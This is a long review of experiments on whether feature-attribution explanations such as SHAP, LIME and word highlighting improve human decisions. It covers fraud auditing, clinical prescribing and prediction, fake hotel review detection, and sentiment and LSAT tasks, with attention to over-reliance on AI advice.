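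For each case, participants saw the model's score and judged whether the case was a risk. They rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing. Each person reviewed some cases with attributions and others without, in random order and without knowing which definition was in use.

The table shows odds ratios, with approximate 95% confidence intervals derived from the published standard errors. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to cases without an explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average across definitions.

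| Definition | Missing features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | The average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | Other cases, keeping each case's values together | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
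| Joint-marginal | Other cases, drawing each feature separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | Similar cases | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases that reach a different prediction | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | Cases with model scores in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

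No attribution definition significantly changed accuracy, and the typical review took between 0% and 16% longer with attributions. But the accuracy intervals are wide, so the audit does not rule out a useful benefit. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the joint-marginal definition would run from about 71% to 84%.

The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is a little too strong. All eight estimates are above 1, but only four of their intervals exclude 1, and the interval for filtered conditional barely does.

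The figures also combine all participants and datasets, so they do not show how attributions affected the five professionals. The professionals were faster than the other participants but not clearly more accurate.

The conditional and counterfactual definitions raised confidence the most, but their charts were the least accurate. The team had trained neural networks to approximate each definition's attributions quickly enough for a live system. The networks' most important feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in 63% of cases for the conditional definition and 53% for the counterfactual, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six.

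### Automatic scores and perceived clarity

Developers often assume that people find an attribution clearer if it is sparse, meaning that a few features account for most of it. They also test faithfulness by removing features in order of importance to see how quickly the model's confidence falls (deletion), or adding them back to see how quickly it rises (insertion). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such measures predicted participants' ratings, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

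None of the scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and people were less confident with sparser attributions. The zero baseline had the best faithfulness score on deletion but the lowest clarity rating. Filtered conditional had the best faithfulness score on insertion and the sparsest attributions, but the second-lowest clarity rating.

The screen always showed only the four features with the largest scores, which weakens the test of sparsity. A sparse attribution and one spread over 50 features both appeared as four bars, so participants never saw the clutter that sparsity is meant to avoid.

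### Does higher confidence mean automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues infer a severe risk of it because people's confidence rose while their accuracy did not. That pattern is worrying, but it does not show that people followed the model more often. Someone could make the same decisions and rate their confidence as strong instead of moderate.

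Unchanged accuracy does not rule out automation bias either, because people could have followed both right and wrong scores more often, with the two effects cancelling out. The paper does not compare how often people followed wrong scores with and without attributions, which would test this directly. It reports that people were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, but this could be because they followed bad scores or because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Either could happen without attributions.

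Higher confidence could still do harm if it made analysts less willing to ask for a second opinion. Analysts in the audit could not ask for one, but those in the 2024 experiment could escalate a transaction. They escalated 2.2% of transactions with the score alone and between 2.6% and 3.2% with genuine attributions, so there is no sign that attributions made them less cautious. These are only 11 to 16 transactions per arm, too few to rule out a modest effect.

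## Clinicians given attributions from patient records

Like the fraud analysts, doctors who work from patient records read tables of data, here ages, test results, drugs and past diagnoses. In experiments published between 2017 and 2025, clinicians saw an AI's predictions or treatment advice for patients, along with attributions meant to show which facts most affected its output. The advice often influenced the clinicians, but none of these experiments clearly shows that adding attributions improved their decisions more than the advice alone did.

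### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

The best-known favourable result comes from Prescience, a system that estimates a patient's risk of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) for anaesthetists. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues introduced it in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018). The team included both inventors of SHAP, and the display resembles a SHAP chart, with purple bars for features that raise the risk and green bars for features that lower it.

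In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the usual odds. A normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, shallow breaths by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors together by 1.2. Multiplying these four numbers gives 2.4.

A preprint by Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, describes a test with five practising anaesthetists. They estimated patients' risk of hypoxemia from replayed records of past operations, in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each anaesthetist saw the Prescience model's risk estimate and explanation alongside the patient's data for about half the cases, and only the patient's data for the rest.

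The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case that led to hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements were statistically significant (P < 0.0001), but the test can't show whether the explanations contributed to them, because no arm gave anaesthetists the risk estimate without the explanations. An anaesthetist who copied the estimate and ignored the coloured bars would have scored 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it, higher than the anaesthetists scored with the full display. The estimate alone could therefore account for the entire gain. Lundberg and colleagues also note that when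 anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The P-values account for chance in which cases were chosen but not in which five doctors took part. According to the University of Washington (2018), the researchers deliberately picked hard cases for the test during surgery, such as patients whose blood oxygen was stable for ten minutes and then dropped. The team extrapolated from these cases to estimate that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States, assuming that doctors currently anticipate 15% of episodes.

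Explanations might also help anaesthetists decide what to correct, which the test did not measure. A bar for shallow breathing points to a problem the anaesthetist can correct immediately, and about 20% of the predicted risk during surgery came from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control. However, an attribution does not show what would happen if the doctor changed a setting. The model associated high oxygen concentrations with a higher risk of hypoxaemia, possibly because doctors give more oxygen to patients who are already in danger. Turning down the oxygen in response could harm the patient.

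*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* (2024), a later randomised trial, found much smaller gains from machine learning. Clinicians predicted complications after surgery with or without a model's help. For death, their AUC was 0.793 with help and 0.780 without it (P = 0.76). For acute kidney injury, it was 0.734 with help and 0.688 without it (P = 0.06). The confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about 0.10, while the anaesthetists had gained 0.12 and 0.16 with Prescience. The trial used different models and outcomes, so it does not refute the earlier result. It also compared help with no help, so the effect of any explanation is again unknown.

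### Right and wrong advice on antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) included advice without an explanation in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, and they made some of the advice wrong on purpose. In August 2019, 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, each chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients in 17 scenarios, shown in random order. Five scenarios had no AI advice. In the other 12, the AI recommended a drug, which was a good choice in eight scenarios and a poor one in four.

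Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose. The recommendations came with one of four displays:

- no explanation
- a placebo sentence, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation
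- prescribing rules written by experts, such as a preference for sedating drugs if the patient has insomnia

Accuracy without any advice was 0.357.

| Display | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All displays | 0.384 | 0.299 |

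Wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy, from 0.357 to 0.299 (p = 0.0018). Right ones did not significantly improve it.

Feature-based explanations showed no sign of reducing the harm from wrong recommendations. Accuracy was lowest (0.262) when clinicians saw these explanations with wrong recommendations, and this was the only display with a significant drop compared with no advice (p = 0.004). Accuracy was 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation, but the difference was not significant, so these results don't prove that the explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that people may find simple explanations especially convincing, but the experiment can't confirm this.

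Clinicians also did not follow most of the correct recommendations. Following a correct recommendation scored 1, so an average of 0.384 means that clinicians followed at most about 38% of them. Accepting every recommendation, right or wrong, would have scored 0.667 overall. One possible reason is that the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

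The researchers simulated the recommendations, so the highlighted facts could not be faithful to a real model. The experiment tests how clinicians respond to this kind of display, and better attributions might have had different effects. Clinicians' own ratings would not have revealed the harm, because they rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 and 3.52 on a five-point scale). The type of explanation did not significantly affect these ratings or the clinicians' confidence.

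### Prescribing in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive-care doctors on patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients on a computer, some in each of four arms:

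- the patient's data only
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI's suggested doses
- the data, the AI's doses and an explanation

The AI, trained on the records of 17,083 patients, sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. These features help explain why the patient belongs in the group but not why the AI recommends a particular dose for that group, so the list is at best a partial attribution of the recommendation.

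The researchers measured how far doses differed from those that doctors in the data-only arm chose for the same patients.

| Added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts with the AI's doses were statistically significant, both with and without an explanation. The explanation did not make them any larger.

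These figures count differences from the unaided dose in either direction, so they don't strictly measure movement towards the AI's dose. Suppose doctors without help gave 200 ml and the AI suggested 300 ml. Doses of 290 ml and 110 ml would both count as a shift of 90 ml, although only the first is closer to the suggestion. Doctors also differ from one another, so some shift would appear even if the extra information had no effect. The 70 ml shift with other doctors' doses was not significant (p = 0.872).

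Doctors did not find the explanations very useful. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Some commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the AI when they saw an explanation. A hospital that chose an explanation by asking doctors how useful they found it would therefore learn little about its effect on their prescriptions.

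There is no agreed correct dose for patients like these, so the experiment could not show whether the AI's influence was good or bad. Later experiments used simulated patients and AI doses that experts had judged safe or unsafe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), researchers recorded where doctors looked as they assessed six simulated sepsis patients. The doctors looked significantly more at unsafe dose suggestions than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when a suggestion was unsafe. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dose without turning to the explanation to check it. How useful the doctors said the explanations were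 again did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

### Weight of advice

Explanations did appear to increase the AI's influence in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing the AI's advice, in six vignettes for each of three displays: the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both the chart and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the displays to balance out practice effects.

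They measured acceptance by weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used in one of their apartment-price experiments. It is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six, and the surgeon orders five. The surgeon has moved three units across a gap of four, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The measure is undefined if the surgeon and the AI agree from the start, because there is no gap.

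Acceptance was higher with the clinical explanation than with either of the other displays. The averages by rank were as follows.

| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences between the three displays were significant for faculty (p = 0.001) and residents (p = 0.004) but not for fellows (p = 0.135). Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings correlated with acceptance, unlike the usefulness ratings in the intensive-care experiment.

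Nobody saw the clinical explanation without the SHAP chart, so the study can't show whether the chart added anything to the explanation. Clinicians may simply find words easier to understand than charts. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public compared SHAP with another attribution method, and the format often mattered more than the method. They rated the other method higher, apparently mainly because they preferred text to charts. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts, but several found the labels and units unclear until someone explained them.

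### Movement and correctness

A higher weight of advice is an improvement only if the advice is better than the person's first answer. The surgeon who moves from two units to five has a weight of advice of 0.75 in every row below.

| Units the patient needs | Error before the advice | Error after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 too few | 1 too few |
| 3 | 1 too few | 2 too many |
| 2 | None | 3 too many |

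The 2025 study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which measures whether the final decision was right. Its results could mean that clinical explanations helped doctors recognise good advice, or that they made all advice more persuasive. Telling these apart requires cases with known answers, including some where the AI is wrong.

High compliance can hide serious over-reliance. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, clinicians deciding whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital followed 86% of the AI's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues say that the AI was wrong in every case, but Orlowska, describing what seems to be the same study, reports that it classified 50% of the cases correctly. If Orlowska's figure is right, the clinicians followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every correct one.

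Two other studies measured correctness. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted outcomes for real lung-cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65% (P = 0.0431), about 16 more correct answers out of 200. As with Prescience, the predictions alone could account for the whole gain, and seeing the same patients a second time may also have helped.

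*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared several AI displays with the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Participants recommended further tests for 51% of patients without strep when they saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction, 45% when they saw information about the AI's general performance, 40% when they saw examples and 30% when they saw the Centor score. The differences between the three AI displays were not significant (p = 0.387), so the study does not show that attributions caused more unnecessary testing than the other AI displays did.

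No 2026 trial seems to have tested whether attributions from patient records improve clinicians' accuracy or patients' outcomes. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed work up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in the field, but that hospitals had adopted few of the prediction models and researchers had no standard way to evaluate explanations. The nearest new evidence comes from a study of images of skin conditions, described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), in which clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

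## Spotting fake hotel reviews with highlighted words

Lay people looking for fake hotel reviews have almost nothing to check an attribution against, unlike clinicians, who can use their medical training. Without help, they do little better than chance, while a simple classifier is right nearly nine times in ten. In experiments published since 2018, highlighted words often made people more accurate, apparently in large part because they followed the classifier more often. Most of the gain disappeared when people worked without the highlights.

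### Why researchers use this task

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues collected genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels and paid Mechanical Turk workers to write fake ones. The workers had seen each hotel's name and website but had not stayed there. The collection later grew to 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Researchers know from each review's source whether it is fake, and participants need no special training to attempt the task.

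According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), volunteers correctly judged 57% of the positive reviews and 61% of the negative ones. Accuracy may be this low partly because readers tend to trust what they read, as Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012) note in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*. People who invent a stay often name the city or mention a husband or a vacation, while real guests say more about concrete things such as the bathroom and the location. These differences are hard to notice in a single review, but a classifier can find them by counting words across hundreds of reviews.

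The gap between people's accuracy and the classifier's leaves plenty of room for attributions to help. There is less room in tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, which people do well unaided. The gap also makes results harder to interpret, because anything that persuades people to copy the classifier will raise their accuracy.

### Highlights, labels and stated accuracy

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) gave people increasing amounts of help from a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for every word in the review. Each arm had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice examples. Each worker earned a dollar, plus two cents for every correct answer.

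Some workers saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted, either all in one colour or in darker shades for larger weights. The highlights did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that could have revealed the classifier's prediction. Other workers saw the predicted label, with or without further information.

| Shown with the review | Human accuracy |
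|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Highlighted words | Slightly higher |
| Predicted label (AI-only arm) | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87.0% |

The label alone added 10.8 percentage points, and shaded highlights added another 10.6. Without the label, both kinds of highlight had a small but statistically significant benefit. Lai and Tan suspect that even this benefit depended on the practice examples. One fake practice review had "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

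If the highlights had taught people to recognise fake reviews, they should have helped more without the classifier's label. But a highlighted "my" may also be more informative when people know the classifier called the review fake. We can't distinguish between these explanations from accuracy alone.

No arm combined highlights with the stated accuracy. The accuracy statement alone worked about as well as the highlights, although it contained no information about the individual review.

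### Better judgement or more deference

Lai and Tan also measured how often people agreed with the predicted label. People who saw the label with shaded highlights agreed 78.7% of the time. Those who saw it with randomly chosen words highlighted agreed 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw the label alone. If the label-only group followed correct labels at least as often as wrong ones, as Lai and Tan report, its published accuracy implies that it agreed at most about 66% of the time. Random highlights therefore increased agreement by more than half as much as shaded highlights did.

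The same figures show how little of the accuracy came from choosing well when to agree. Suppose someone follows the classifier on a random share $r$ of the reviews and gives the opposite answer on the rest. Their expected accuracy is

$$0.87\,r+0.13\,(1-r).$$

With $r=0.787$, agreeing equally often at random would give an accuracy of 71.2%. People with shaded highlights scored 72.5%, only 1.3 points more. Their accuracy and agreement together imply that they followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI-only arm, people followed at most about 66% of the wrong labels, so the highlights may have increased over-reliance.

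People also followed the classifier more often when Lai and Tan falsely told them that it was only 50% accurate than when they gave no accuracy at all. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the effect. Almost any extra detail, it seems, can make a label more persuasive unless people understand that it is a reason for doubt.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the experiment and separated two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is more likely to be right from those where the person is. The first loss was similar whether people saw highlights or the classifier's stated accuracy, but the second was smaller with the stated accuracy. This is surprising because the stated accuracy was the same for every review. Perhaps people who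 knew that the classifier was usually right overruled it only when they had a strong reason.

Deferring to the classifier is sensible for someone who can barely beat chance, since copying every label would have scored 87%. But people who merely defer won't catch the classifier's mistakes, and Lai and Tan warn that its accuracy on these reviews may not carry over to deception in general. An experiment can expose the problem by including more reviews that the classifier gets wrong. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), the classifier was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews, so participants who copied it would score only 60%.

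### Training people before the task

If people can learn the classifier's patterns in advance, they might judge reviews better without copying its answers. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested this in three preregistered experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups.

In the first experiment, one group read guidelines, for example that fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives and genuine ones more concrete language. Three groups worked through ten example reviews, guessing whether each was fake before seeing the right answer, the classifier's prediction and the highlighted words. A fifth group had both guidelines and examples, and a sixth had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

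Trained people were right about 60% of the time. All five trained groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for training with the guidelines (p = 0.0175) and with randomly selected examples (p = 0.007). The two more elaborate ways of choosing examples had no detectable advantage.

This modest gain remained when people had no help during the task, but the attributions may not have caused it. Guidelines without highlights worked about as well as highlighted examples. People who saw the examples also learned the right answers, and no group saw the same examples without highlights.

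Participants' opinions of the training were a poor guide to whether it helped. As many as 90% of the group given both guidelines and examples found the training useful, but they did not do significantly better than the untrained group (p = 0.10).

In the second experiment, all participants received the combined training but had different help during the task. Highlights in a single colour had no significant effect (p = 0.67). Highlights in red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70% (p < 0.001). Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy did not significantly improve accuracy further. About 8% of the people who had red and green highlights beat the classifier on their 20 reviews, compared with 0.4% of participants in the first experiment.

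Lai and colleagues conclude that coloured highlights let people perform well while leaving them more control over the decision than an explicit label would. However, the colours can reveal much of the classifier's prediction. In one example from the training, seven words were red and three were green, and the classifier had classified the review as deceptive. A reader could reach the same answer by counting colours, without understanding why any of the words mattered. Counting colours would also explain why single-colour highlights did not help and why the label added so little once people could see red and green. The experiment did not test whether people did this, so they may have used the words more thoughtfully.

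Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest that many people learned the words without understanding why they mattered. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why particular words pointed to a genuine or fake review, and 7 of them relied on memorised words or patterns. One said that "My husband" and "Chicago" were deceptive. Such a rule could easily fail elsewhere. Lai and colleagues point out that a review of a New York hotel might mention Chicago because the reviewer had stayed in both cities and was making a specific comparison.

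The third experiment compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. BERT was more accurate (90.9% compared with 86.3%), but people did best with the linear classifier's red and green highlights, followed by LIME's red and green highlights for BERT. They did worst with single-colour highlights based on BERT's attention, a measure of how heavily the network weights each word. Training the participants improved their accuracy with all three kinds of highlights.

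This may be because a linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so people can learn what that word indicates. BERT may treat "my" differently from one review to the next. Researchers have continued to use LIME highlights for BERT on this task, for example in *To Err Is AI!* (2024).

### Editing reviews to change the verdict

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested what people had learned about a classifier rather than how well they judged reviews. Its 173 Mechanical Turk workers first guessed how the classifier would label a review, a task known as forward simulation. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, ideally enough to reverse it. They could see the confidence change as they typed. Their edits could not change the experience the review described, so they could replace "My husband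 and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

Each person worked on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews. Most groups saw highlights, but only on the practice reviews. Each group had about 25 people.

Besides LIME and integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues used a linear model to explain BERT. They trained it to reproduce BERT's predictions on 13,700 other hotel reviews, which it did with 88.2% accuracy, and highlighted words according to its weights. One group also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. This list describes the model in general, so it is not an attribution for one prediction.

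| Classifier and explanation during practice | Average fall in confidence, practice | Average fall in confidence, test | Verdicts reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 8.0 points | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own weights | 21.3 points | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 10.7 points | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 10.2 points | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 16.5 points | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
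| BERT, imitator's weights | 22.6 points | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word list | 29.9 points | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

LIME did not help even while people could see it. Integrated gradients helped during practice, but the benefit disappeared in the tests. The linear classifier's own weights kept an advantage of about three points in the tests. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it only at the 10% level, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The effect of the imitator's weights alone was also not significant at the 5% level in the tests.

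Only the group with the word list clearly kept its advantage once the explanation was gone. That group lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations, and the share of verdicts it reversed was 18.7 percentage points higher. A short list is much easier to remember than highlights scattered over 20 reviews, and about one in five edits used words from the list, both in practice and in the tests.

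People followed LIME's highlights, so its failure does not seem to be due to inattention. With LIME, nearly half of all the word substitutions people made were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, a higher share than with any other method. But changing these words contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than changing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator, which suggests a problem with the faithfulness of LIME's highlights.

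Even the best explanation did not help people predict the classifier's verdicts. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5% across groups, with no significant differences, although the average worker tried about 225 versions of the reviews. Someone can know that removing "my" makes BERT rate a review as more genuine without knowing how BERT combines all the words to reach a verdict. The editing task is also closer to evading a fake-review detector than to spotting fake reviews, so success at it may not lead to better decisions.

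### Highlights compared with written reasons

The students who could not see why the highlighted words mattered wanted reasons, which a newer study provided. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared word highlighting with explanations written by ChatGPT, using product reviews instead of hotel reviews. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Alqaraawi and colleagues used for images.

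The 166 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw both explanations for each of six reviews. They rated which was better on a five-point scale from −2 (strong preference for highlighting) to +2 (strong preference for the written explanation).

| Measure | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
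| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

All six preferences were statistically significant. However, the five measures other than mental effort were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.99) that they probably reflect a single overall preference more than five separate advantages.

Participants said that highlighting showed which words mattered but not why. Many found it confusing or arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights". A few liked highlighting because it was quick to read. Some found the written explanations too long and suggested combining them with highlighting.

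Written explanations can also describe problems that no single word reveals. ChatGPT's explanation for one review mentioned that the writer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. Readers can check this against the review and judge how suspicious it is.

However, "help with the decision" was the participants' own impression. Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether either explanation helped people identify fake reviews. ChatGPT also classified every review in the study correctly, so the study could not test whether its explanations would make people accept a wrong classification.

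The researchers told ChatGPT to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" based on cues that ten people had mentioned in interviews about how they spot fake reviews. The explanations were therefore designed to sound plausible, but the study did not test whether they reflected how ChatGPT reached its verdicts. The cues may not be reliable either. For example, the interviewees were suspicious of long, detailed reviews, but in the hotel collection concrete detail was a sign of a genuine review. The reviews the interviewees had in mind may differ from hotel reviews, but people judge hotel reviews poorly without help, which is a reason to test such cues before building explanations around them.

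## Judging sentiment, toxic comments and chatbot answers with highlights

People are much better at telling whether a book review is favourable than at spotting a fake hotel review, so they can plausibly catch a classifier's mistakes about sentiment. In experiments published between 2018 and 2025, crowd workers, quiz players and students judged text with words or phrases highlighted. The highlights often saved time but seldom made decisions more accurate overall, and in some experiments people noticed fewer of the AI's errors.

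### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in earlier studies, including those on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that it would have done better without them. Bansal and colleagues set a higher standard called complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This requires each to correct some of the other's mistakes.

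They therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. In two tasks, people judged whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. The third used multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. In pilot studies, people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the chosen reviews and 65% of the questions, so a typical person would gain nothing by copying every recommendation.

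The experiments involved 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers, with about 100 in each arm. Each worker judged 50 reviews or 20 questions. For reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, and learned after each review whether they were right. One arm worked without AI, and the others had the following help:

- The confidence-only arm saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was.
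- The top-class arm also saw highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, according to LIME.
- The top-two arm saw highlights in different colours for the positive and negative classes.
- The adaptive arm saw highlights for both classes when the AI's confidence was below about 89%, and otherwise only for its answer.
- Another adaptive arm saw phrases that a researcher had picked as convincing evidence for each class.

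The LSAT task used short written arguments instead of highlights, because highlighting words cannot easily show that two statements contradict each other. The LSAT results therefore apply to written arguments, not feature attributions.

On all three tasks, every arm with AI help did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. For beer reviews, unaided people averaged 82% accuracy, the confidence-only arm 89% and the top-class arm 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

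| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class and confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive and confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Top class and top two | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The confidence score was already very informative. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. Someone who accepted all 25 confident recommendations and judged the other reviews with the 82% accuracy of unaided people would get 44.5 of the 50 right on average, or 89%, the same as the confidence-only arm. The less confident cases may have been harder for people too, but the example shows how much a score alone can help. Every arm with AI help had this score, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would help people who don't see one.

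### Accepting right and wrong recommendations

For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

These effects nearly cancelled out overall. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a one-percentage-point rise in how often people accept its right recommendations offsets a drop of about five points in how often they reject its wrong ones.

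Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and the feedback after each review may have taught them to ignore the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. The paper tests overall accuracy for significance but doesn't test accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the differences between tasks may partly be due to chance.

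Bansal and colleagues designed the adaptive display to make people think harder when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident, so doubting it more helps only if people doubt it on the seven it got wrong.

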